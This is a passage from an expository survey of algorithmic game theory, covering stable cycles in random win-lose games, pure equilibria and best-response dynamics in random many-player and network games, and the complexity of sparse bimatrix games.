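The cycle runs from row 1 to column 1, then to row 2, column 2 and back to row 1. The four cells where these rows and columns meet form a game of matching pennies in which the row player now wins when the choices differ. Row 3 receives an arrow from column 1 but not from column 2, and column 3 receives one from row 2 but not from row 1, so the cycle is stable.

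In the equilibrium, each player plays each of their first two strategies with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2. Row 3 and column 3 also earn 1/2 against this mixture, so neither player gains by switching. If row 3 won against column 2 as well as column 1, it would earn 1 and the mixture would no longer be an equilibrium. The game has no pure equilibrium, because every row of $B$ and every column of $A$ contains a one but no cell pays both players 1.

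### Why the search almost never fails

A typical random game in the middle range has many cycles, and the search fails only if all of them are unstable. Collevecchio and colleagues bound the probability of this by considering cycles that share no vertices. Whether a cycle exists and is stable depends only on the arrows leaving its own vertices, so these events are independent for disjoint cycles. The probability for one cycle can then be multiplied over a number of cycles proportional to $n/\ell$, which makes the failure probability exponentially small.

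A game with no stable cycle of length $2\ell$ has either fewer than $n/(2\ell)$ disjoint cycles of that length, or at least that many, all of them unstable. The proof bounds the probability of each case separately.

For the first case, if a largest possible set of disjoint cycles of length $2\ell$ has fewer than $n/(2\ell)$ members, it uses fewer than half of the rows and half of the columns, so the remaining halves contain no such cycle. There are at most $4^n$ ways to choose these halves. For any one choice, Janson's inequality, which bounds the chance that none of many weakly dependent events occurs, makes the absence of cycles extremely unlikely if their expected number is much greater than $n$. The full game has about $(np)^{2\ell}/\ell$ cycles on average, so $\ell$ has to be large enough for this to be well above $n$.

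For the second case, two given columns of a cycle both lose to a given outside row with probability $p^2$. There are about $n$ outside rows, and at most $\ell^2/2$ pairs of columns. The same holds with rows and columns swapped, so a cycle is unstable with probability at most $\ell^2np^2$. If $\mu$ is the resulting bound on the average number of unstable cycles, the chance of finding $m$ disjoint ones is at most

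$$\frac{\mu^m}{m!} \le \left(\frac{e\mu}{m}\right)^m, \qquad \mu = \ell\,(np)^{2\ell}\,np^2 .$$

With $m = n/(2\ell)$, this is small enough if $\mu$ is well below $n$. The cycle length must therefore be chosen so that the game has many more than $n$ cycles, but far fewer than $n$ unstable ones. Writing $p = n^{-1+\delta}$ turns these two requirements into

$$\frac{1}{2\delta} < \ell < \frac1\delta - 1 ,$$

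apart from small corrections. For $p=n^{-0.7}$ the only possible value is $\ell=2$, and for $p=n^{-0.9}$ the search can use $\ell=6$, 7 or 8. Sparser games need longer cycles because they have fewer short ones.

Step 1 cannot bound the last term of the running time, but it matters when $p$ is close to $1/n$. The required $\ell$ then grows with $n$, and checking all supports of that size takes more than polynomial time. The algorithm rarely has to check them, because a pure equilibrium is missing with probability at most $e^{-n^2p^2}$, which is small enough to more than offset the extra time.

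### Where the counting needs help

At $\delta=1/4$ the inequalities require $\ell$ to lie strictly between 2 and 3, so no whole number satisfies them. None does for $\delta$ from $1/3$ to $1/2$ either. In narrow bands around $p=n^{-3/4}$ and $p=n^{-2/3}$, Collevecchio and colleagues use a technique called sprinkling. They start with a slightly smaller probability $p_0$, for which a game has at least $n/100$ disjoint stable cycles except with exponentially small probability. They then change each zero into a one with a small probability, chosen so that each payoff is then one with probability $p$. No arrow disappears, so all the cycles survive, but each becomes unstable with probability of order $np^2$. Around $p=n^{-2/3}$ this is of order $n^{-1/3}$, so the probability that about $n/100$ cycles all become unstable is below $e^{-cn}$ for any fixed $c$ once $n$ is large enough.

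For larger $p$, up to about $10^{-25}/\sqrt n$, unstable cycles of length 4 outnumber $n$ and the counting argument fails. The proof therefore considers only cycles whose two rows are close together in the numbering, which leaves far fewer to count. Two given rows lie on a common 4-cycle with probability about $n^2p^4$, so a row should have a partner within the next few multiples of $1/(n^2p^4)$ rows. The proof goes through the rows in order, looking for a partner within about a million times that distance, and shows that each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.99999, whatever happened before. This gives at least $n/100$ disjoint cycles, or a pure equilibrium, except with probability $e^{-2n}$.

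One step in this last case looks incomplete. The bound on unstable cycles covers only pairs of rows that both lose to at least three common columns, but a cycle is already unstable if both of its rows lose to a single column outside it. The theorem remains plausible, since a given 4-cycle in this range is unstable with probability at most about $2np^2$, which is below $10^{-49}$.

The full list of ranges is as follows, with the two unsolved ones included:

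| Range of $p$ | What the algorithm looks for |
|---|---|
| up to $0.385/n$ | pure equilibria |
| $0.385/n$ to $(\log n)^9/n$ | open |
| $(\log n)^9/n$ to $0.26\,n^{-2/3}$ | stable cycles whose length depends on $p$ |
| a narrow band around $n^{-3/4}$, inside the previous range | stable cycles of length 6 |
| $0.26\,n^{-2/3}$ to $512\,n^{-2/3}$ | stable cycles of length 4 |
| $512\,n^{-2/3}$ to about $10^{-25}/\sqrt n$ | stable cycles of length 4 with nearby rows |
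| about $10^{-25}/\sqrt n$ to $0.977/\sqrt n$ | open |
| from $0.977/\sqrt n$ | pure equilibria |

If $p$ shrinks like $cn^{-a}$, open cases arise only when $a=1$ or $a=1/2$. But the constants are so extreme that the range beginning at $(\log n)^9/n$ is empty unless $n$ exceeds about $10^{59}$, and the range beginning at $512\,n^{-2/3}$ is empty unless $n$ exceeds about $10^{166}$. The theorem therefore describes how the average grows in the limit and gives no guarantee for a particular game that a computer could store.

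### The cases still open

In both open ranges a large random game almost certainly has a pure equilibrium, so again the only difficulty is the average running time. If $p=c/\sqrt n$, the chance that no cell pays both players 1 is about $e^{-c^2n}$, while the fallback's running-time bound is $e^{0.955n}$. For $c=0.9$ their product grows like $e^{0.145n}$. Stable cycles are less reliable here than in sparser games, because the average number of outside rows that win against both columns of a 4-cycle is about $c^2$, which does not shrink as the game grows. A general algorithm with a better worst-case bound than $2.598^n$ would narrow both open ranges.

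In the lower range, each row has between 0.385 and $(\log n)^9$ ones on average. When $np$ is below 1, the expected number of cycles of length $2\ell$ is about $(np)^{2\ell}/\ell$, which falls as $\ell$ grows, and there are never enough cycles to cover a fixed share of the graph. Win-lose games with at most two ones in each row and column can be solved in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (2026) proves that allowing three makes the problem PPAD-hard in the worst case. This does not settle the random case, because the theorem concerns specially constructed games.

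Collevecchio and colleagues also leave open whether any algorithm takes polynomial time on average when payoffs are normal or uniform, the question Bárány and colleagues originally asked. Their method relies on payoffs being 0 or 1. Suppose row 1 earns 1 against column 1 and 0 against column 2, and row 2 does the reverse. If another row earns 0.9 against both columns, it is not the best response to either, but against an even mixture it earns 0.9 while rows 1 and 2 earn 0.5. In a win-lose game, a row that is not a best response to either column earns 0 against both, so it also earns 0 against any mixture of them.

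Cycles are also much rarer with continuous payoffs. Karelas and colleagues show that if each strategy has one arrow, to its unique best response, a random game with independent payoffs has about $\tfrac12\ln n$ cycles on average. This is about seven for a million strategies, whereas the argument for win-lose games needs a number roughly proportional to $n$.

No published proof appears to have settled these questions by December 2026. Karelas and colleagues, two of whom worked on the win-lose theorem, cited the theorem in October 2026 but reported no progress on the open cases. That month, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of AI-generated results, many with computer-checked proofs, but did not list the problems they solve.

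## Random games with many players

A game in which $m$ players have $n$ strategies each has $n^m$ pure strategy profiles, and its payoff table lists every player's payoff at each one. With two strategies per player, the table has about 32 billion entries for 30 players and more than $10^{32}$ for 100. Scanning the table finds every pure equilibrium in time roughly proportional to its size, but a table for 100 players is too large to write down. A more useful measure of difficulty is therefore how much of the table an algorithm has to see, counted in *payoff queries*. In each query, the algorithm names a profile and receives every player's payoff there. Another question is whether players who keep switching to better strategies reach an equilibrium, and how long they take.

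Babichenko (2013) proved in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* that, for some constant ε, the worst-case number of queries needed to find a well-supported ε-equilibrium is exponential in the number of players $m$, even with two strategies per player. The constant is $10^{-8}$, according to *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013).

In a random game with 60 players, the same accuracy takes no queries. Uniform play is an approximate equilibrium, as in large random two-player games, and it becomes far more accurate as players are added. If each of $m$ players has two strategies and the opponents play uniformly, each strategy's expected payoff is the average of $2^{m-1}$ independent payoffs. For $m=60$ and payoffs in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that any of these averages is more than $5\times10^{-9}$ from the mean of the payoff distribution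 below $10^{-10}$. Uniform play is therefore almost certainly a well-supported $10^{-8}$-equilibrium.

With three or more players, a linear program can no longer find an exact equilibrium from its supports, because the indifference conditions contain products of unknown probabilities. Most research on large random games therefore concerns pure equilibria.

### How many pure equilibria there are

With continuous payoffs, the expected number of pure equilibria is 1, as with two players, because each of the $n^m$ profiles is an equilibrium with probability $n^{-m}$. Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini proved in 2000 that the distribution of this number tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows, or as the number of strategies grows for at least two players. A large game therefore has a pure equilibrium with probability about 63%.

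The Poisson limit arises because the profiles are nearly independent of one another. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends only on what each player would earn there and by deviating alone. Two profiles share such payoffs only if they differ in a single player's strategy, and then they cannot both be equilibria. Each profile has just $m(n-1)$ neighbours of this kind. A general bound by Richard Arratia, Larry Goldstein and Louis Gordon then puts the variation distance from the Poisson distribution at no more than

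$$\frac{1+m(n-1)}{n^m},$$

which is about 0.00002 for 20 players with two strategies each.

As with two players, the number of pure equilibria grows without limit when the players' payoffs are positively correlated, and the probability that one exists tends to 0 when the correlation is negative. Rinott and Scarsini proved this for normal payoffs with the same correlation $\rho$ between any two players at each profile, as Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) recount in *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*. The negative case applies only to a fixed number of players with many strategies, because $m$ variables cannot all have pairwise correlations below $-1/(m-1)$. At $\rho=1$, where all players have the same payoff, the expected number of pure equilibria when each player has two strategies is $2^m/(m+1)$, or about 50,000 for 20 players.

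Ties also create equilibria. Amiet and colleagues studied games with $m$ players, two strategies per player and independent payoffs, any two of which are equal with probability $\alpha$. At any given profile, the probability that a player has no reason to switch is $(1+\alpha)/2$, so the expected number of pure equilibria is $(1+\alpha)^m$. They proved that for $\alpha>0$ the actual number is close to this, with normally distributed fluctuations of order $(1+\alpha)^{m/2}$. If fair coin flips decide whether each payoff is 0 or 1, then $\alpha=1/2$, and a game with 100 players has about $4\times10^{17}$ pure equilibria, or about 3 in $10^{13}$ of its profiles.

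### Best-response play as a walk on a cube

In *best-response play*, one randomly chosen player at a time switches to a best response if that improves their payoff. With $m$ players and two strategies each, the strategy profiles are the corners of an $m$-dimensional cube, and each edge joins two profiles that differ in one player's strategy. An arrow along the edge points to the profile that player prefers, and there is no arrow if the player is indifferent. Play follows the arrows at random, and a pure equilibrium is a corner with no arrow leading out.

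Each edge has an arrow in a given direction with probability $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$, independently of the other edges. Amiet and colleagues used this to connect the game with *percolation*, in which each edge of a graph is open with some probability and one studies the connected pieces that the open edges form. One can find every corner that play can reach from a starting corner by exploring outwards one edge at a time. An edge leads to a new corner only if its arrow points away from the explored region, which happens with probability $\beta$. The reachable region therefore has the same distribution as the connected piece around the starting corner when each edge is open with probability $\beta$. By percolation theory, with probability tending to 1, one giant piece contains almost every corner and every other piece has at most $1/\log_2\!\big(2/(1+\alpha)\big)$ corners.

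This gives a sharp threshold at $\alpha=1/2$. If $\alpha<1/2$, a path of improving moves almost certainly leads from the starting profile to every pure equilibrium. If $\alpha>1/2$, the number of unreachable equilibria grows without limit as the number of players $m$ grows. This is because a profile where all $m$ players are indifferent is an equilibrium that no improving move leads to, and the expected number of such profiles is $(2\alpha)^m$.

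Play can also get stuck in a *trap*, a group of profiles that it circulates among forever because no arrow leads out. Reversing every arrow leaves the distribution of the game unchanged and turns a trap into a group that no outside arrow enters. Apart from a case that almost never occurs, a trap must therefore fit inside one of the small pieces. But a trap needs at least four profiles, because the shortest cycle on a cube is a square. For $\alpha$ below $2^{3/4}-1\approx0.68$ the small pieces have at most three, so there are almost certainly no traps. Amiet and colleagues concluded that for $0<\alpha<2^{3/4}-1$, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability tending to 1. For $\alpha=0$ it does so if one exists.

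When $\alpha$ is above 0.68, there are exponentially many traps. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, proved that play still reaches an equilibrium before any trap, with probability tending to 1, for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. Their theorem covers any process that starts at a fixed profile, moves between neighbouring profiles until it reaches an equilibrium, and chooses each move using only the arrows around its current position. The process must take each improving move with probability at least $\kappa_1 m^{-\kappa_2}$, for some positive constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. The theorem therefore also covers a walk that ignores payoffs until it reaches an equilibrium.

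The process tends to reach an equilibrium rather than a trap because equilibria greatly outnumber traps. A corner is an equilibrium if none of its $m$ edges leads out, whereas a square is a trap only if none of its $4(m-2)$ outer edges leads out. Ignoring factors polynomial in $m$, there are about $\big((1+\alpha)/2\big)^{3m}$ square traps for each equilibrium. The proof must also account for traps and equilibria occurring close together, so it groups them into clusters and shows that the process can visit a great many clusters, nearly all of which contain only equilibria.

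### More strategies and the order of moves

With more than two strategies per player, the arrows are no longer independent, because once the other players' strategies are fixed, all of a player's arrows point to the same best response. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) handled this case for payoffs without ties. They call a game *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every profile that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. There are positive constants $c$ and $\delta$ such that, if no player has more than $\delta\sqrt{m/\log m}$ strategies, all but a fraction $e^{-cm}$ of the games with a pure equilibrium are connected.

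In a connected game, play is certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually if, in each period, every player switches to a best response with some fixed probability and otherwise stays put. This rule uses only a player's own payoffs and everyone's last moves. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no rule of this kind works in every game with a pure equilibrium. Their counterexample has a cycle of profiles, at each of which only one player wants to move. If that player's payoffs were different, the profile would be an equilibrium and the other players would have to stay put. Because the others cannot see that player's payoffs, they must also stay put in the actual game, so play never leaves the cycle. Johnston and colleagues later showed that such games are rare.

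If the number of players is fixed and the number of strategies grows, a small share of games stays unconnected. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, found that this share tends to about 1.3% of the games with a pure equilibrium for three players and 0.002% for four. Tracing play backwards from an equilibrium suggests why. Along each player's direction lie $n-1$ profiles from which that player would switch to the equilibrium. Each of them is a best response for a given other player with probability $1/n$, so about $m-1$ further directions lead back from them on average. The trail in one direction dies out with probability $y$, the smallest positive solution of

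$$y = e^{(m-1)(y-1)} .$$

All $m$ trails die out with probability $y^m$, which is 0.0084 for three players. Dividing this by the 63% chance that a game has a pure equilibrium gives the 1.3%. For two players, $y=1$, so the trails always die out and the connected share tends to 0.

The order of moves also matters. In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) found that if more than two players take turns in a fixed cyclic order, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is of order $n^{-(m-1)/2}$, up to a polynomial factor. For 21 players with two strategies each, that is about one in a thousand before the polynomial factor. As in two-player games, play in a fixed order usually gets stuck in a cycle, whereas a random order lets play escape.

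### Reaching an equilibrium takes exponentially long

These results guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium, but not that it does so quickly. Johnston and colleagues expect their rule to take exponential time, and Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong leave the analysis of running time to ongoing work. When each player has two strategies and payoffs are independent, a short argument gives an exponential lower bound on the time.

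Suppose players or an algorithm compare one player's two payoffs at a time. Each comparison involves two profiles. Until a comparison involves a particular profile, nothing seen so far affects the chance that it is an equilibrium, which is $\big((1+\alpha)/2\big)^m$. After $T$ comparisons at most $2T$ profiles have come up, so the probability that any of them is an equilibrium is at most

$$2T\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\right)^m .$$

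In a random game with 30 players and no ties, it takes more than 50 million comparisons to have a 10% chance of reaching an equilibrium. If the payoffs are fair coin flips, a game with 100 players takes more than 150 billion comparisons for the same chance, even though it has $4\times10^{17}$ equilibria. Using payoff queries, which involve $m+1$ profiles where a comparison involves two, changes these numbers little.

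For fixed $\alpha>0$, guessing profiles at random does as well as best-response play up to a constant factor, if the search rejects each guess as soon as it finds a player who would rather switch. Both methods take exponential time because equilibria are rare, so no other rule can avoid exponential time unless the payoffs have some structure.

### Random games on a network

One natural structure is a network in which each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of their neighbours. With two strategies and $d$ neighbours, a player's payoff table has $2^{d+1}$ entries, so the whole game is short to write down when $d$ is small. Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel studied such games with independent continuous payoffs in *Connectivity and equilibrium in random games* (2011).

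The expected number of pure equilibria is 1 on every network, because each player is at a best response with probability 1/2. But a game can still be very unlikely to have one. Suppose 100 players form 50 separate pairs. Each pair has no pure equilibrium with probability 1/8, so the whole game has one with probability $(7/8)^{50}$, or about 0.1%. Games with at least one have nearly 800 on average.

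Connected networks with few neighbours per player behave similarly. Daskalakis and colleagues looked for two neighbours who play matching pennies against each other whatever everyone else does. One of the two always wants to switch, so the game has no pure equilibrium. They call this structure *indifferent matching pennies*, and it is a certificate of non-existence that anyone can check by reading two players' tables. If a network has $k$ links that share no players, and the players on them have at most $d$ neighbours each, then a pure equilibrium exists with probability at most

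$$\exp\!\left(-k\,8^{-2^{2d-2}}\right).$$

For fixed $d$, the probability that a pure Nash equilibrium exists shrinks exponentially as the network grows. A search through the links finds a certificate of non-existence in polynomial time with high probability, although proving non-existence on such networks is coNP-complete in the worst case.

The certificates are common only when $d$ is very small or the network is enormous. On a ring, where $d=2$, a direct count shows that each link has a 1/128 chance of providing a certificate. With 1,000 players, there are 500 separate links, and the probability that at least one provides a certificate is 98%. On a square grid, where $d=4$, the chance per link is about one in two billion. Smaller grids may still lack pure equilibria, but they would rarely contain a certificate that proves it.

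Random games on well-connected networks behave like random games in which everyone affects everyone. Daskalakis and colleagues show that the number of pure equilibria in an $m$-player game tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1 if every group of up to $m/a$ players has at least $a$ times as many neighbours as members, where $a=(1+\varepsilon)\log_2 m$ for some $\varepsilon>0$. The logarithm appears because whether one profile is an equilibrium can depend on whether another is only if, for some player, every neighbour plays the same action in both. For a player with $d$ neighbours and a random second profile, this has probability $2^{-d}$, so $d$ must exceed $\log_2 m$ for this to be unlikely to happen to any of the $m$ players.

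On a random network that links each pair of players with the same probability, adding links first destroys pure equilibria and then restores them:

| Average number of neighbours | Pure equilibria in a large game |
|---|---|
| at most $c/m$ | at least one, with probability at least about $e^{-c/2}$ |
| well above $1/m$ but below $\tfrac12\ln m$ | almost certainly none |
| between $\tfrac12\ln m$ and $2\ln m$ | unknown |
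| above $2\ln m$ | Poisson with mean 1 |

In the second range, the network contains many pairs of players linked only to each other, and some of these pairs almost certainly play matching pennies. Such pairs disappear at about $\tfrac12\ln m$ neighbours. Above $2\ln m$, the theorem shows that an equilibrium exists with probability about 63% but gives no way to find one.

Random games with many players are thus easy in fewer ways than random two-player games. Approximate mixed equilibria become even easier to find, and if players move in random order, simple play almost always eventually reaches a pure equilibrium when one exists. But without a network or some other structure, finding a pure equilibrium takes time exponential in the number of players, even in a typical game.

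## Sparse games

A bimatrix game is *k-sparse* if every row and every column of $A$ and of $B$ contains at most $k$ non-zero payoffs. Such games look as if they should be easy to solve, because describing one takes about $2kn$ numbers instead of $2n^2$, and each strategy affects the payoffs of only a few of the opponent's strategies. Many network problems also become easy when every node has few neighbours.

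Barman (2014), in *Approximating Nash Equilibria and Dense Subgraphs*, instead defines sparsity by the number of non-zero entries in each column of $A+B$. This number is at most $2k$ if both matrices are $k$-sparse, but it can be small even when $A$ and $B$ contain no zeros. It is 0 for every zero-sum game.

### Few payoffs, many strategies

A game with sparse payoffs can still have only equilibria with large supports. In generalised matching pennies, each row and column of each payoff matrix has just one non-zero entry, but the only equilibrium uses every strategy.

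Chen, Deng and Teng (2006), in *Sparse Games Are Hard*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a sparse game is PPAD-hard, even approximately, with an error that shrinks only polynomially. In the usually cited version, each row and column has at most ten non-zero payoffs and the error is of order $n^{-6}$. Earlier hardness proofs built circuits from small games that act as gates. Some of these gates compared a probability with a fixed number, which required the same non-zero payoff in every cell of a column. Chen and colleagues redesigned these gates and used circuits in which each value feeds at most two gates.

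### Win-lose games with at most two ones

Nash equilibria are easy to find in win-lose games where each row and column of each matrix has at most two ones. Chen and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for such games, and *Efficient Computation of Nash Equilibria for Very Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games* (Codenotti, Leoncini and Resta, 2006) gives one that runs in time proportional to $n$.

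The algorithm uses the same graph as the work on random win-lose games, in which each strategy has an arrow to every strategy that wins against it. Here each vertex has at most two arrows in and at most two out. We can assume that no cell gives both players a payoff of 1, since such a cell is a pure equilibrium. We can also assume that every vertex has an arrow out, since a strategy without one gives a pure equilibrium if it wins against anything and can be deleted otherwise.

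Following arrows from any vertex eventually leads back to a vertex already visited, which closes a cycle. The algorithm needs a stable cycle, meaning that no outside vertex receives arrows from two vertices on the cycle. At each vertex with two outgoing arrows, it crosses out one, but it never crosses out two arrows into the same vertex. It then follows the remaining arrows until they close a cycle. This cycle is stable because the algorithm crossed out every arrow from the cycle to an outside vertex, and never two into the same vertex.

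The algorithm can find such a choice by linking two arrows if they leave the same vertex or enter the same vertex. Each arrow has at most one link of each kind, so the arrows form chains and closed loops along which the two kinds alternate. The algorithm follows each chain or loop in one direction and crosses out the first arrow of each pair that leaves the same vertex. This fails if every vertex has three arrows in and three out, because the algorithm would have to cross out two arrows leaving each vertex but could cross out only one entering each vertex.

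The cycle may have extra arrows between its own vertices, and the algorithm uses some of them as shortcuts. A shortcut keeps the cycle stable if the first vertex it skips receives no second arrow from the shortened cycle. When no such shortcut is left, any vertex that receives two arrows from the cycle receives them from vertices that each send two arrows to the cycle. The algorithm gives those senders weight 1/2 and every other vertex on the cycle weight 1, so each vertex on the cycle receives a total weight of 1. A vertex outside the cycle receives at most one arrow from it, and therefore a total weight of at most 1. Rescaling each player's weights to sum to 1 gives an equilibrium.

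In this game, a cycle passes through every strategy, from row 1 to column 1, row 2, column 2 and so on to column 4 and back:

| Row player's payoff, column player's payoff | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Two extra arrows run from row 1 to column 3 and from row 3 to column 1. Rows 1 and 3 therefore get half the weight of rows 2 and 4, so the row player chooses the four rows with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The column player chooses each of the four columns with probability 1/4. Every column wins with probability 1/3 and every row with probability 1/4. If the algorithm instead crosses out the arrows from row 1 to column 1 and from row 3 to column 3, and starts at row 1, it finds a shorter cycle through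 rows 1 and 4 and columns 3 and 4. Each player then mixes evenly over two strategies.

### Planar games

Addario-Berry, Olver and Vetta (2007), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for finding Nash Equilibria in Planar Win-Lose Games*, solved win-lose games whose graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing arrows. A row of such a game may contain many ones, but the game is sparse on average. If no cell gives both players 1, Euler's formula allows at most $4n-4$ arrows among the $2n$ vertices.

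The algorithm first restricts the game to a part of the graph that no arrow leaves and in which every vertex can reach every other. Addario-Berry and colleagues proved that in any planar drawing of this part, the boundary of some face is a stable cycle. The vertices of that cycle always contain a stable cycle with no extra arrows between its vertices, and uniform play on this second cycle is an equilibrium, so the algorithm only has to check the faces one by one.

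Planarity is a strong restriction, and Addario-Berry and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be common among games. They give a non-planar graph with three rows and three columns that has no stable cycle without extra arrows, so their proof needs planarity. Datta and Krishnamurthy's *Some Tractable Win-Lose Games* (2010) extends the method to some non-planar graphs by splitting a graph at pairs of vertices whose removal disconnects it, finding a suitable cycle in each part, and joining these cycles.

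### Three ones are enough for hardness

Liu and Sheng (2018), in *On the Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Sparse Win-Lose Games*, proved PPAD-hardness for win-lose games with on the order of $\log n$ ones per row and column. This left open every constant above two. In 2026, Eleni Batziou, John Fearnley, Abheek Ghosh and Rahul Savani settled all these cases in *The Complexity of Sparse Win-Lose Bimatrix Games*. They proved that finding a well-supported equilibrium with an error of order $n^{-17}$ is PPAD-hard even with three ones per row and column. The boundary for win-lose games therefore lies between two and three ones per row and column. Neither this theorem nor the algorithms for two ones cover games with two non-zero payoffs per row and column when those payoffs can differ from one.

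The reduction turns a PPAD-hard problem about circuits into a game among many small players with two actions each. Each small player plays separate two-player games with at most two others and adds up the payoffs, which are 0, 1 or 2. The small players form two sides, and only players on opposite sides interact.

A bimatrix game then represents these small players, $m$ on each side. The row player chooses a small player on the left and an action for that player, and the column player does the same on the right. If both do this, they receive the payoffs from the small players' game. These payoffs give at most two non-zero entries in any row or column of either matrix.

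Each big player also has $m+2$ extra strategies. For every small player on the other side, one of these strategies gives a payoff of 8 whenever the opponent names that small player. In equilibrium each big player uses all of its extra strategies, so they must have the same expected payoff. The opponent must therefore name every small player equally often. The extra strategies add only one non-zero payoff to each existing row and column of either matrix, so the game is 3-sparse, with payoffs 0, 1, 2 and 8.

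What remains is to replace the payoffs of 2 and 8 with ones while keeping the game 3-sparse. To halve an 8, the reduction replaces its column with two columns, which the column player uses with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$. It also adds two rows that the row player must mix, one paying 2 against the first column and the other paying 1 against the second. The row player is indifferent between them only if $2c_1 = c_2$. A payoff of 4 in the second column is then worth

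$$4c_2 = 8c_1,$$

as much as an 8 in the first. Doing this twice turns each 8 into a 2, but the method can go no further because the new rows themselves contain a 2.

A similar construction with three equally likely columns turns a 2 into two ones. A row with two 2s would then end up with four ones, so the reduction first replaces the two columns involved with three whose probabilities satisfy $c_1 = c_2 + c_3$. A single 2 in the first column can then replace both 2s. The reduction has eight such steps, four for each player, and each multiplies the error by a factor of order $n^2$, so a hardness result for errors of order $1/n$ becomes one for errors of order $n^{-17}$.

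### Why a fixed error makes these games easy

For any fixed $k$ and ε, an ε-equilibrium of a $k$-sparse game is easy to find. Shang-Hua Teng observed that uniform play by both players is a $k/n$-equilibrium, because every strategy earns at most $k/n$ against it. With three ones per row and column and a million strategies, for example, neither player can gain more than 0.000003 by deviating. Uniform play is therefore an ε-equilibrium whenever $n \ge k/\varepsilon$, which leaves only finitely many sizes of game to handle. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou noted that finding an equilibrium of a sparse game was the first PPAD-complete problem known to be so easy to approximate.

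The hard games are hard only at high accuracy for the same reason. Each player must spread probability over all the small players, so the payoffs that carry information about the circuit are of order $1/n$, and any larger error hides them. If the game with payoffs 0, 1, 2 and 8 has $N$ strategies per player, finding a well-supported ε-equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below $1/(48N)$. Uniform play achieves $16/N$, only a constant factor larger, without any computation, since no row or column gives a player more than two 8s.

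Uniform play can give the players low payoffs. If some cell pays both players 1, they could each earn 1 in equilibrium, but uniform play gives them at most $k/n$. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's original algorithm avoids this problem. Lipton (2009), in *Nash Equilibrium for Sparse Games*, sketches the proof, which starts from an exact equilibrium and rounds every probability to a multiple of $\varepsilon/(2k)$, leaving zeros at zero. Each strategy has a non-zero payoff against at most $k$ of the opponent's strategies, so its expected payoff changes by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and the rounded pair is a well-supported ε-equilibrium. Each player has at most $n^{2k/\varepsilon}$ such rounded strategies, so for fixed $k$ and ε the algorithm can try every pair and choose the one with the highest total payoff.

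### When only the sum of the payoffs is sparse

If $A+B$ is sparse but $A$ and $B$ are not, uniform play can be far from an equilibrium. For example, in a zero-sum game where one row always pays the row player 1 and every other row pays 0, that player can gain almost 1 by leaving uniform play. Barman showed how to find an ε-equilibrium in time

$$n^{O\left((\log s)/\varepsilon^2\right)},$$

where no column of $C = A+B$ has more than $s$ non-zero entries and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. For constant $s$ this is a PTAS.

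The obstacle is again the product term $x^{T}Cy$ in the sum of the players' possible gains. If someone supplied the vector $u = Cy$ for some equilibrium, that term would become $x^{T}u$, which is linear. The algorithm tries many candidates for $u$. In a simple version that Barman describes, it looks for mixed strategies $x$ and $y$ and numbers $v$ and $w$ that satisfy

$$(Ay)_i \le v, \qquad (B^{T}x)_j \le w, \qquad |(Cy-u)_i| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad x^{T}u \ \ge\ v+w-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

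for all $i$ and $j$. This is a linear program for each fixed $u$. Since $x$ is a probability distribution, $x^{T}u$ and $x^{T}Cy$ differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, so the players' possible gains sum to at most ε. Conversely, an exact equilibrium satisfies the conditions whenever every entry of $u$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the corresponding entry of its own $Cy$.

The remaining question is how many candidates the algorithm has to try. The vector $Cy$ is a weighted average of the columns of $C$. Carathéodory's theorem states that any weighted average of vectors with $d$ coordinates is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them, which does not help when $d = n$. Barman's approximate version removes the dependence on $d$. It measures vectors by the *p-norm*,

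$$\|z\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Suppose every vector in a set has $p$-norm at most $\gamma$, for some $p \ge 2$. Then any weighted average of these vectors is within $p$-norm distance $\delta$ of an unweighted average of $4p\gamma^2/\delta^2$ of them, with repeats allowed.

The proof treats the weights as probabilities, which makes the weighted average $\mu$ the mean of a randomly drawn vector, and then averages $m$ independent draws. For $p = 2$ the variances of the draws add, so the expected squared distance between their average and $\mu$ is at most $\gamma^2/m$ in any number of dimensions.

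For larger $p$, Barman compares the average with that of a second independent sample instead of with $\mu$, which cannot make the expected distance smaller. The difference between two independent draws has the same distribution as its negative, so attaching a random sign to each difference does not change the distribution. Khintchine's inequality bounds the expected $p$-norm of a sum of vectors $z_i$ with random signs by $\sqrt{p}\,\big(\sum_i\|z_i\|_p^2\big)^{1/2}$. The expected distance from $\mu$ is then at most $2\gamma\sqrt{p/m}$, which equals $\delta$ when $m = 4p\gamma^2/\delta^2$, so at least one sample has an average within $\delta$ of $\mu$.

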